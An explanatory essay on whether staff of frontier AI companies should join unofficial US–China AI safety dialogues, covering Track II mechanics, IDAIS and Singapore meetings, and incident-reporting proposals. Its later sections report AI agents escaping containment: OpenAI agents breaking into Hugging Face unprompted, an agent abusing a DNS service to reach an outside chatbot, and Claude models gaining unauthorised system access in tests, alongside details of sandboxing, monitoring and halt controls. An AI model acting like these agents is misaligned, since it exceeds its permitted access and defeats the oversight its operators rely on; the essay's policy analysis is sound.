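# Should AI Company Staff Take Part in Unofficial US–China Safety Dialogues?

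## What are unofficial US–China AI safety dialogues, and who usually attends?

Unofficial US–China AI safety dialogues are closed meetings at which American and Chinese experts discuss the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence without speaking for their governments. Experts from other countries often join them. Topics range from autonomous weapons to the risk that terrorists could use an AI model to help make a pathogen. Any agreements the participants reach do not bind governments, but the organisers hope that ideas from the meetings will reach officials who can use them.

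Most people at these meetings have been professors, retired officials, think-tank researchers and eminent computer scientists. The models at or near the highest level of capability, though, come from what are called frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in the West, and DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Zhipu AI in China. Organisers have to decide whether to invite these companies' current employees, and the answer depends a good deal on what the meetings are for and how they work.

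### Official, unofficial and in between

Unofficial dialogues, which diplomats call Track II, are talks between people from different countries who don't represent their governments. In official talks, or Track I, the participants are government representatives and can make commitments on their governments' behalf. Ryan Hass, a former US official who directs the China centre at the Brookings Institution, said in the Brookings podcast episode *From Geneva* (2026) that Track II participants are usually former officials and experts with no government affiliation.

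In Track 1.5 dialogues, non-governmental experts meet officials who attend unofficially. The third China-US Track 1.5 Dialogue met in Beijing in August 2026. According to MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026), representatives of Chinese government agencies and local authorities attended alongside think tanks and American participants including the Asia Society. The agenda covered trade and political trust as well as AI.

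Unofficial dialogues can't decide anything, but R. David Edelman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who has taken part in the Brookings dialogue with Tsinghua University and once worked in government, gave two reasons for holding them on the Brookings podcast. The first is deniability. Participants can explore where two countries' policies might overlap, while both governments remain free to use some of the results or none. The second is that outsiders have a hundred hours to spend on one subject, and serving officials do not. Edelman claimed only that a Track II group may come up with better ideas than diplomats would otherwise have had, not that it ever has better access than they do.

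### How an unofficial dialogue works

A think tank, university or non-profit in one country usually hosts the dialogue with a counterpart in the other. Philanthropic foundations and the hosts tend to pay, which keeps the meeting somewhat independent of both governments, though less so in China, where the leading universities are public. Each host normally chooses the guests from its own side. Hosts invite people by name, and personal contacts strongly influence whom they choose.

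Participants attend in a personal capacity, so what they say neither represents nor binds their employers or governments. They can therefore float proposals that their governments have not approved, and the other side cannot later hold those governments to them. The convention is easiest to believe when the speaker has left office or holds an academic post. Participants still have their inside knowledge, however, and listeners may take their remarks as a hint of what their institutions think.

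Many such meetings also adopt the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it or who attended. Participants must be able to share the content if the meeting is to influence anyone outside it, though people often mistake the rule for a promise of secrecy. The rule depends on trust and on participants wanting to be invited back, and it offers no protection against someone who reports to an intelligence service.

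Some participants assume that what they say will be reported to the other side. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* gives an unusually full account of one series, which brought Americans and Chinese together in Thailand in May 2024. A former senior US official who attended, speaking anonymously, assumed that every meeting included someone whose job was to collect information on the Americans. The official did not mind, because the Americans wanted to share information and Chinese intelligence would deliver it faster.

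The same account describes what participants do in the meetings. They started by agreeing on what terms meant. Jack Shanahan, a retired lieutenant general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, joined around 2020 and found that the two sides misunderstood each other about lethal autonomous weapons until both wrote down their definitions. The group then moved on to role-play. In one exercise, a weapon from one invented country kills a pilot from another, and the first country tries to show that an algorithm malfunctioned and that nobody intended the death. The players soon saw that no one would believe this unless the first country had already done a great deal of work on safety standards and openness about its systems. The former official thought this persuaded the Chinese participants that general principles would not be enough. By 2024 the group was drafting guidelines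 on testing, including how a country should investigate an accident and keep the weapon out of service until it had fixed the fault.

Ideas from the dialogues reach governments informally. The American team met Pentagon officials before leaving for Thailand and planned to meet them again afterwards. The anonymous participant told DefenseScoop that former officials can also debrief their old colleagues over a beer, and the Americans hope something similar happens in Beijing. In the same report, a participant argued that without these dialogues, AI would probably not have been among the subjects Presidents Biden and Xi agreed on in November 2023, because officials first had to become comfortable enough with such a complicated topic to recommend it. That explanation is believable, but it comes from someone who has devoted years to the process, and nobody can test whether the presidents would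 have agreed on AI without the dialogues.

### The main series

Brookings and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run a dialogue on AI and national security since 2019. Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, appeared with Edelman in Geneva in mid-2026 to describe the dialogue's work. Hass called its progress over the seven years jagged, because some rounds seemed to achieve nothing and then the talks suddenly moved forward.

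The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) began in 2023. They bring together leading scientists, including Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, who have both won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. The dialogues focus on the possibility that humans lose control of very capable AI systems. IDAIS also publishes joint statements with the signatories' names. After a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, the signatories proposed "red lines" for AI development, one of which would forbid systems that can copy or improve themselves without human approval. Signing such a statement exposes a person more than talking under the Chatham House Rule, even if they sign only in a personal capacity.

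The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank whose researchers follow Chinese AI policy closely, holds its own dialogues between American and Chinese experts.

There are other dialogues too. Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety and often carries information between Chinese and foreign experts, counts twelve Track II dialogues between China and the West. Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat, cited that figure in the newsletter ChinaTalk in September 2026. The count includes Western countries other than the United States, so there are at most twelve strictly US–China series.

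### The official talks they feed

The first official US–China meeting on AI took place in Geneva in May 2024, in the same week as the meeting in Thailand. Hass called it "shambolic" and blamed poor diplomatic preparation, which left the two sides with different expectations of the agenda. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* says the US sent technical experts, while China sent political and foreign-policy officials. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests the delegations differed because Washington treated the talks as a specialised channel for managing risk, while Beijing saw them more as part of building a steadier relationship, much like earlier talks on climate. Even so, later in 2024 the two countries agreed that humans should keep control over nuclear weapons.

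Two years after Geneva, the governments had still not held a second round of talks on AI. Then President Trump visited Beijing on 13–15 May 2026, and the Chinese foreign ministry announced that he and President Xi had agreed to set up an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected talks within four to eight weeks, according to Concordia AI's newsletter *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. They took place about four months later, on 20 September, when Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that the United States proposed at the meeting that each country notify the other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. The Chinese commerce ministry described the meeting as the two countries' first AI dialogue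 under their economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

In 2024 the White House National Security Council and the State Department led the official talks for the American side. Trade negotiators now run the channel on both sides, which researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai attribute to the trade teams' frequent and stable contact. Retired diplomats or generals who rely on old colleagues to pass on their ideas may therefore find that fewer of those colleagues handle the subject.

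Within a week, the proposal had become an agreement. After Xi's state visit to Washington, both governments said they had established the dialogue and would create a channel for AI incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Their names for the dialogue differ. The White House text uses "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI, while the Chinese text uses "AI"; ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two side by side. Both governments promised another exchange in or by November.

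In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare methods of testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. In the remarks reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he did not mention a separate session of the AI dialogue. The presidents are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

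Many details of the incident channel are still undecided. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said who would staff it, which incidents would count, or what should follow an alert. Even once a channel is set up, calls may go unanswered. Kimmel recalls that during the 2023 spy-balloon crisis, the US defence secretary tried to reach his Chinese counterpart on a phone line meant for such situations, but the Chinese military did not connect the call.

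Xiao Qian's published views are weak evidence that some of this began in unofficial dialogues. On 12 May 2026, just before the Beijing summit, she urged the two countries to avoid sweeping frameworks and work on narrow matters, including technical exchanges on safety evaluation and a way of communicating about AI incidents. By November both were on the official agenda. But the American side made the incident proposal, and many people were asking for something similar, so the match shows little more than that Track II participants and officials were thinking along the same lines.

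Kimmel also found a gap between the official and unofficial sides. He asked seven former US officials with experience of official talks, and six people active in Track II or AI safety, to rate twelve possible topics for official dialogue by value and feasibility. Both groups thought cooperation was valuable. The former officials thought productive talks were more likely than not on only two topics: nuclear risk and the use of new models to fix security holes in open-source software. The other group was more hopeful about almost every topic. The result is weak evidence because the sample was only thirteen people, drawn from Kimmel's contacts and their referrals, but it fits a common complaint that unofficial groups produce ideas governments can't negotiate.

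### Who comes, and who is missing

The people named so far are fairly typical of those who attend. Shanahan, Hass and Edelman once served in government. Xiao and her Tsinghua colleague Sun Chenghao are university researchers. Sun told Lim and Kok that an incident channel would need designated contacts and an agreed way of classifying incidents. Bengio and Yao are respected scientists. These categories can overlap, particularly on the Chinese side, where universities and think tanks often have close ties to the state.

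Few on this list can say from current experience what happens inside a frontier AI company. That matters more in AI than it did in nuclear arms control because, as Edelman pointed out, the private sector invented modern AI with help from academia, and no state has a monopoly on it. Kimmel puts frontier laboratories first among the places outside policy circles where governments should look for expertise, and Lim and Kok name private-sector involvement as a missing element in the proposed alert system. The official agenda also makes company knowledge important, because company employees test most advanced models before release and will often be the first to know when a model does something dangerous. In July 2026, a swarm of about 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An outside expert can discuss how two governments should classify such an event, but will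 have trouble saying what the company saw, or could have seen, in the first hour.

On 23 September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI publicly addressed the UN Security Council, and both asked for international reporting of AI incidents (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). They spoke as heads of their companies, so listeners could allow for their companies' interests. A researcher or policy specialist invited to a Track II meeting is instead asked to speak only for herself, while still working for her company. The other participants may include an employee of a rival firm that US agencies have accused of copying American models. Some company employees have already accepted such invitations. How does their participation affect them and the others at the meeting?

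## When have AI company staff taken part so far?

Staff of Western AI companies met Chinese experts in private before the US and Chinese governments held any official talks on AI. The earliest known meetings took place in Geneva in July and October 2023, and the Financial Times revealed them the following January. Scientists and policy specialists from OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere, a Canadian developer of language models, met experts from Tsinghua University and other state-backed Chinese institutions. The Shaikh Group ran the talks. It is a private mediation organisation that specialises in conflict regions such as the Middle East, according to Asia Business Daily's *Advanced Technology Hegemony War US-China AI Safety 'Secret Meeting'*.

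ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu did not take part. Google DeepMind received a briefing on the talks but did not attend, according to Firstpost's *US-based AI companies like OpenAI, Anthropic have been secretly engaging with Chinese* (2024). Il Sole 24 Ore's *Artificial intelligence, secret summit between US and Chinese companies* mentions only Tsinghua and state institutions on the Chinese side, although its headline suggests that Chinese companies took part.

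The participants discussed misinformation, threats to social cohesion, investment in safety research, and policy proposals connected with the UN Security Council's first meeting on AI and the UK's AI Safety Summit. One participant told the Financial Times that international safety standards would be impossible without agreement among "this group of actors". If that is right, the group should also have included the Chinese firms that would have to apply the standards.

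It is also unclear how much the governments supported the talks. Firstpost says that the White House and British and Chinese officials supported them. Il Sole 24 Ore says only that the organisers briefed officials of the three governments beforehand. Both accounts come from the same unnamed negotiator, and the weaker one is safer to rely on, since officials can let a private meeting go ahead without endorsing it. The three companies and Tsinghua declined to comment.

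### Company names on the IDAIS statements

There is better evidence of who took part in the IDAIS series than in Geneva, because signatories of the IDAIS joint statements usually list their employers. AI company staff have signed several of the statements, although the Safe AI Forum, the non-profit behind the series, takes no money from AI companies.

No AI company staff signed the statement from the first IDAIS meeting, held at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, at the end of October 2023. Nearly all the signatories came from universities, research institutes and non-profits. Three Western companies had sent people to meet Chinese experts behind closed doors in Geneva that month, so at least some firms were willing to join such talks at the time.

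Two senior people from Chinese frontier AI companies signed a statement in Beijing in March 2024: Zhang Peng, the founder and chief executive of Zhipu AI, and Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance. Nobody from a Western company signed it. The signatories wanted to ban AI that copies or improves itself, seeks power, deceives its creators or helps people build weapons of mass destruction. So Zhang endorsed limits on products his own company might one day make, although his signature did not commit Zhipu to anything.

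The Venice meeting in September 2024 was the first with signatories from both a Chinese and a US AI company. They were Tang Jie, Zhipu's chief scientist and a professor at Tsinghua, and Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic and a professor at New York University. All the signatories called for international agreements on AI emergencies, stronger safety guarantees from developers, and research into ways of checking developers' and states' safety claims.

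Bowman signed again in Shanghai in July 2025, alongside Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of StepFun, a Shanghai developer of large models. IDAIS says the discussions there focused on evidence that AI systems can deceive people and undermine efforts to control them. The signatories wanted developers to face mandatory safety evaluations, tests designed to provoke dangerous behaviour, and monitoring before and after release. They also wanted an international body to help verify that no AI system crossed agreed red lines.

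The statements from these four meetings have a little more than a hundred signatures in total. Six are from staff of companies that develop large general-purpose models. Four Chinese staff members signed once each, and Bowman, the only Western one, signed twice. No one signed as an employee of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, DeepSeek, Alibaba or Moonshot AI.

The total depends slightly on who is counted. Tian Tian, chief executive of the Chinese AI security firm RealAI, signed in Beijing and Shanghai, but RealAI does not compete with Zhipu or OpenAI at the frontier. Dan Hendrycks signed in Shanghai as director of the non-profit Center for AI Safety, and also listed advisory roles at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and at Scale AI, which supplies training data. Zhang Ya-Qin, a co-founder of IDAIS, is a former president of Baidu. All three know something about how companies work, but none was then an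 ordinary employee of a frontier AI company.

Lists of signatories also don't show exactly who attended. People can attend and decline to sign, perhaps because an employer objects, or sign without attending. Some Chinese executives met the scientists only in separate sessions. The lists are also inconsistent. For example, Zhang Ya-Qin took part in Venice, and IDAIS marks him as a signatory in its directory of participants, but his name is missing from the list under the IDAIS statement.

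The fifth meeting took place at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April 2026. Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) names four academics among the signatories: Andrew Yao, Yoshua Bengio, Zhang Ya-Qin and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. It is unconfirmed whether any company employee joined them.

In the text printed in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2026), the London signatories want governments and developers to agree on the level of hacking ability at which a model must be tested before release, and to put this in a legal compact. They also want developers to give trusted defenders early access to such models, so they can fix weaknesses before attackers find them.

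### Singapore, 2025 and 2026

More company staff have attended meetings in Singapore, where the government has twice gathered researchers to agree on priorities for AI safety research. These meetings are not strictly US–China dialogues. The first, on 26 April 2025, drew more than 100 people from 11 countries, including staff of several governments' AI safety institutes, so it was closer to Track 1.5 than to Track II. But it gave employees of leading Western companies a chance to work with Chinese experts on a shared text.

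The organisers called that text *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025). Its list of participants includes eleven people from Western developers: four from Google DeepMind, two each from OpenAI and Microsoft, and one each from Anthropic, Meta and xAI. The person from xAI was Hendrycks, who signed in Shanghai three months later as an adviser to the company. Euronews (2025) also reported that OpenAI, Meta, Google DeepMind and Anthropic attended.

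The list includes no employees of Chinese AI companies. The Chinese participants came from Tsinghua, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI. The imbalance was the same as in Geneva, with companies on the Western side and universities and institutes on the Chinese side.

A planning committee of eight academics, rather than the company staff, wrote the first draft, drawing partly on research agendas that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already published. The committee sent the draft to all participants and revised it over several rounds of comments. Everyone contributed in a personal capacity, and the text covered only technical research, not policy. An employee could therefore suggest a better way of testing models without having to say what her company thought of regulation.

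Chinese firms joined Western ones at the second meeting, held a year later in May 2026. The resulting report, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), lists more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. They include six employees of Western developers (two from Anthropic and one each from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft) and four of large Chinese technology firms (one each from Alibaba, ByteDance, Ant Group and Huawei). DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Zhipu AI are not on the list.

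This is the clearest known case of several leading companies from each country working on the same document. However, the people named are contributors, and some may have sent comments without travelling to Singapore.

In 2026 the organisers also added a second report, on AI agents, which are systems that can act on a computer or online with little supervision. For this report, Casper and colleagues gathered information from developers about how they manage the risks in practice, and arranged it under ten principles. One is that an agent should have no more access than its task requires, and another is that people must be able to interrupt it. Companies in both countries sell agents, so the new subject may have made it easier to attract Chinese firms, though their interest could have had other causes.

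### Concordia AI's visit to OpenAI

Company staff can also learn about the other country from an intermediary, without meeting anyone from its companies. In October 2026 a delegation from Concordia AI visited OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco and briefed employees, including technical staff, on China's approach to AI safety. The delegation also visited technology companies in New York and Washington and attended an invitation-only AI conference in Berkeley. *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a Politico report on the trip.

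Brian Tse, Concordia's chief executive, and his colleague Kwan Yee Ng said the discussions covered Chinese AI research, safety concerns and whether countries could coordinate to slow the development of increasingly powerful systems. As the visitors, they have an interest in their trip appearing useful. Google DeepMind has also joined discussions that Concordia hosted. Anthropic did not respond to requests for comment.

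Ng said the American researchers particularly wanted to know whether China would consider slowing down if the United States did, and how seriously Chinese companies took the risks. Employees of those companies could have answered the second question from experience, while Concordia could give only an informed outsider's view.

### How often companies from both countries met

The public record below covers July 2023 to October 2026. For the IDAIS and Singapore meetings, the numbers are counts of signatories or named contributors from companies that develop large models.

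| Date and place | Convenor | Western company staff | Chinese company staff | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July and October 2023, Geneva | Shaikh Group | OpenAI, Anthropic, Cohere; numbers unknown | None reported | No known public statement |
| October 2023, Oxford | IDAIS | 0 | 0 | Call for coordinated action on AI safety |
| March 2024, Beijing | IDAIS | 0 | 2 (Zhipu AI, ByteDance) | Proposed red lines |
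| September 2024, Venice | IDAIS, with the Berggruen Institute | 1 (Anthropic) | 1 (Zhipu AI) | Statement on emergencies, safety assurance and verification |
| April 2025, Singapore | Singapore government | 11 (Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic, Meta, xAI) | 0 | Research priorities |
| July 2025, Shanghai | IDAIS, with two Shanghai institutes | 1 (Anthropic) | 1 (StepFun) | Statement on AI deception |
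| April 2026, London | IDAIS, with an Oxford University institute | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Statement on cyberattacks and biological misuse |
| May 2026, Singapore | Singapore government | 6 (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft) | 4 (Alibaba, ByteDance, Ant Group, Huawei) | Research priorities; report on AI agents |
| October 2026, San Francisco | Concordia AI and OpenAI | OpenAI; numbers unknown | None reported | No known public statement |

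Staff of leading US and Chinese AI companies have seldom attended the same meetings. Only three entries list staff from both sides. Two of these, Venice and Shanghai, had one person from each side. The third, a large multinational meeting that a third country's government organised, had several firms from each. There is no confirmed case of a small US–China dialogue with several leading companies from each country.

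When companies from only one side have attended, they have usually been Western. Western companies were in Geneva and at the first Singapore meeting without Chinese counterparts, and the only clear case of the reverse is Beijing in 2024. Some Chinese firms may have been invited but declined, as Chinese firms did when US congressional advisers sought meetings in July 2026.

Some participants think industry is generally underrepresented. In June 2024, Xu and Sun complained in *More Voices Would Help AI Dialogue* that most people at recent Track II dialogues on AI were foreign-policy and military professionals, with few technical experts or industry representatives. They thought this led the groups to concentrate on geopolitics and neglect technical safety. They argued that scientists from companies and universities would know more about the technology and could steer the conversation towards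 practical matters such as test procedures.

Xu and Sun gave no figures, but Sun Chenghao was well placed to know who attends closed meetings because he works at the Tsinghua centre that helps run the dialogue with Brookings. The complaint best fits the series on military AI and national security. IDAIS has many computer scientists but few company staff, while companies made up the Western side in Geneva. More than two years after the complaint, Ruwitch (2026), in *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI*, described the unofficial talks as an informal network of dialogues at think tanks and universities, which suggests that companies had not become regular hosts.

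### What confidentiality hides

The Geneva meetings are in this record only because people who knew about them spoke to the Financial Times, six months after the first meeting. Firstpost reported that the participants were planning further talks, which they had no obligation to announce either. If this record counts too few meetings, an organiser who respects the Chatham House Rule cannot correct it.

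More company staff have therefore almost certainly taken part than the public count shows. The undercount is probably largest for the small, regular meetings that publish nothing, where an employee could also speak most freely. Participants in IDAIS and the Singapore meetings are easy to count because the organisers wanted public support for a text.

The staff who take part publicly are also unlikely to be typical. To sign a statement, an employee needs a tolerant employer, or at least the confidence to sign without one. A university post may help, because the person can then sign as a professor as well. Three of the six company signatures on the IDAIS statements came from people with university posts. A policy specialist whose employer lets her attend only if she isn't named would not appear in the public record.

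Confidentiality may also hide meetings between leading companies from both countries, but this is harder to judge. Given the political suspicion on both sides, researchers from OpenAI and DeepSeek, for example, would have strong reasons to keep such a meeting quiet, though journalists would have as much reason to look for it. Journalists found out about Geneva even though no Chinese company was there. Meetings between leading companies may well have happened a few times, but if they were common, more than the occasional pair of signatures would probably have surfaced in three years.

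## What can company staff contribute that others cannot?

Company staff could bring to an unofficial dialogue their knowledge of unreleased models and internal incidents, and first-hand experience of training, testing and containing large models. They can judge whether a company could carry out a proposed rule, and they may be able to change their employer's practices afterwards.

Organisers can get some of what company staff know from other sources. Companies publish system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and the safety tests it went through. Independent evaluators, academics and former employees also know a good deal. The case for inviting a current employee therefore depends on what they could add to these sources.

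### Unreleased models and internal incidents

Companies normally publish system cards when they release a model, so outsiders can learn little from them about unreleased models. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 ran mainly on a research model that the company did not plan to release. OpenAI began its response on 5 July but did not publish its report until 26 August, so an academic at a dialogue in late July would have had little information about the incident.

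There is good evidence that private material of this kind can change an expert's mind. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. All three work for METR, a Californian non-profit that tests frontier models, and they had the internal version of the company's August 2026 report. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough. Examples missing from the public version didn't change that overall verdict, but they led the reviewers to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review was fairly light and based on a single document.

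METR found a similar gap when it looked at how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The public report said the work had sped up, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put its central estimate just below two and called a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. Using this and other unpublished data, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, which two governments discussing early warnings would want to know.

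However, METR's reviewers are outsiders, so their work shows the value of access rather than employment. Some outsiders now have very good access. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October, and *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes an arrangement that lets METR researchers use internal systems much as employees do. Evaluators can also compare companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in the pilot assessment behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, and an employee of one would not normally see inside the others.

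Evaluators still need employees to explain what they are looking at. METR's staff held about fifteen interviews during their weeks at Anthropic. METR's earlier *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) relied on written answers and interviews with key employees. Evaluators also need the company's permission to repeat what they learn. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep it from other developers. Neither an evaluator nor an Anthropic employee could reveal that evidence at a dialogue with Chinese experts.

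Evidence from inside a company can also be worse than public evidence. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on whether a model could automate research and development, and found that the company had counted one missing survey answer as a "no". METR thought the evidence in the report was inadequate but agreed with the conclusion, because of METR's own later tests and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating a key field of research.

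No Chinese company took part in METR's pilot. Outsiders can test the many Chinese models whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) are free to download, and Shanghai AI Laboratory runs its own evaluations for extreme risks. But a downloaded model contains no record of what went wrong during training. An employee may be the only source on incidents inside DeepSeek or Moonshot AI, if she is free to talk about them at all.

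### Training, testing and containment

Much more of the practical knowledge is public now than when the dialogues began. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, covers the company's precautions from training to release. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), goes through it in detail.

OpenAI now trains its frontier models without an internet connection, behind three barriers. A sandbox limits what the model can access, a virtual machine separates its work from the host computer, and a network boundary cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. To find weaknesses, staff have teams of the company's strongest models repeatedly try to break out. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, it automatically alerts the security team and stops the job. Staff can also halt research jobs from a central control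 system, which cuts off a model's output within 35 seconds.

The account also includes a failure. On 20 September, an agent working on a search task exploited a badly configured DNS service, which matches internet names to addresses, to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring caught this within 15 minutes, and a person began checking three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the job two and a half hours after that. It then suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

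Anthropic also publishes a lot. Its 186-page *Risk Report* (2026) has an appendix on how the company monitors its staff's use of its models, with a section on the limitations. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* adds guidelines on investigating incidents. A diligent professor could read all this in a few days and give dialogue participants a decent briefing on containment.

Someone who knows only the published accounts would have trouble with follow-up questions. Those accounts describe the arrangement a company settled on, but they usually leave out the versions that engineers tried and abandoned, the alarms that go off so often that people ignore them, and how much a precaution slows the work. Someone who has been on call for such a system knows these things from experience. A former employee might know them too, but this knowledge goes out of date quickly. OpenAI rebuilt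 its internal research systems after July, so an engineer who left in June would be describing a setup that no longer exists.

How much company staff can add depends on how technical the conversation gets. In *International AI safety dialogues*, Guest, Aird and Heide (2023) recommended dialogues made up mainly of people with a technical background. They also advised organisers to focus on conceptual questions and set guidelines against sharing technical specifics, because participants might otherwise spread knowledge of how to build more powerful systems. If organisers follow those guidelines strictly, company engineers will have few chances to use the knowledge that only they have.

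Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, who convenes Track II dialogues, would go somewhat further into detail. Before the Beijing summit, he proposed in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026) that the two countries begin by discussing how to test models for extreme risks, including how to organise "red teams" that try to make a model misbehave. But he argued that neither side should explain how it prompts models to disclose sensitive data, or share specialised knowledge in fields such as biology that could increase the risks. Because frontier developers know their own products best, he wanted the US government to work closely with them to keep within those limits, while staying aware of their interests.

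Singer was writing about official talks, and his argument makes a clearer case for consulting AI companies than for including their staff in the talks. A company can tell an American delegation beforehand which subjects to avoid. The argument for including an employee is that a Chinese researcher may ask something nobody prepared for, and a retired ambassador can't tell whether the answer is harmless. An engineer often can, but she also knows more that she could reveal by accident.

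### Whether a company could carry out a rule

Suppose a dialogue proposes that developers must be able to stop any model immediately. OpenAI would miss that requirement by 35 seconds, because its systems store permission checks briefly instead of repeating them constantly. The company is trying to eliminate the delay, and it could already meet a one-minute limit for its research jobs.

That rule might still not solve the problem. In September, more than two hours passed between the first human check and the halt, so a faster switch would have achieved little until somebody decided to use it. A better rule would cover the whole time from detection to halt. OpenAI's published figures are enough to show this, but an employee who was there could explain why the halt took so long and whether the same causes would have delayed another company.

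Employees of Chinese companies would have their own corrections to make. A developer that publishes its model's weights can stop only the copies on its own computers, so a duty to halt "the model" would mean something quite different for DeepSeek than for OpenAI. Most academics in the field would notice that too, but they would be less sure how many people at a mid-sized Chinese laboratory could respond to an alarm at night, or what the company would have to give up to hire more.

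Evaluators who have worked in several companies are probably the best substitute for current staff, followed by people who recently left a company. Both groups also have less reason than an employee to call an unwelcome rule impractical.

### Changing what a company does

Professors can recommend a new procedure and evaluators can publicly criticise the old one, but only people inside the company can adopt the new one. A participant's influence depends on her job. A chief executive can order a change, while a researcher has to persuade her manager, and a policy specialist may have no say over engineering. Guest and colleagues therefore advised organisers to make the limits of each participant's influence clear. Otherwise, other participants may feel misled if her company later does the opposite of what she said.

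Even a junior employee has some ways to act on what they learn in a dialogue. Under OpenAI's disclosure policy, any employee can nominate an incident for publication, and if colleagues disagree, an internal safety group decides. An employee who left a dialogue convinced that the Chinese side should hear about near misses could nominate one. OpenAI has also promised to work with other laboratories on safety standards and to argue for compatible international approaches, so the employee could present the nomination as a way of carrying out company policy.

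Most of the changes on record had other causes. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI paused its largest planned training run of one type after the July break-in. Anthropic discovered an overlooked incident while collecting transcripts to share with METR. The public record of the dialogues since 2023 contains nothing comparable. Confidentiality could hide such a case, but for now this contribution is a reasonable hope that has not been established.

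### An example: which incidents should count?

The American and Chinese governments have promised each other a channel for AI incidents but have not said which incidents it covers. A group of former officials and professors might try to help by drafting this rule: "Each country shall notify the other within 24 hours when the misuse of a deployed AI system causes serious harm." An employee of a frontier company could find a problem with nearly every part of it, even though it sounds sensible.

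"Misuse" implies a person with bad intentions, so the word would exclude incidents like the one at Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* reports that agents in an internal test got past the controls meant to isolate them and targeted Hugging Face, though nobody had instructed them to. "Deployed" would also exclude this case, because the main model was for research only.

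The group might borrow an existing definition of "serious harm." Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports one that requires more than 50 deaths, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The Hugging Face break-in would almost certainly fall short of it. An employee could explain that companies use such figures to plan for the worst, and that one company may have several. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* notes that the company's other safety framework may define catastrophic risk differently. The employee might suggest a different trigger for an early warning, such as a model escaping its containment and entering someone else's system.

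The 24-hour limit would work better if it started when staff confirm a breach, and if companies could send a short first notice with details to follow. If it started with the event itself, companies could miss the deadline before they knew anything had happened. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests. One happened in January 2026, and the company found it only in August. At OpenAI, an internal software service became unstable and stopped on 4 July, and the company began to treat this as a security incident the next day.

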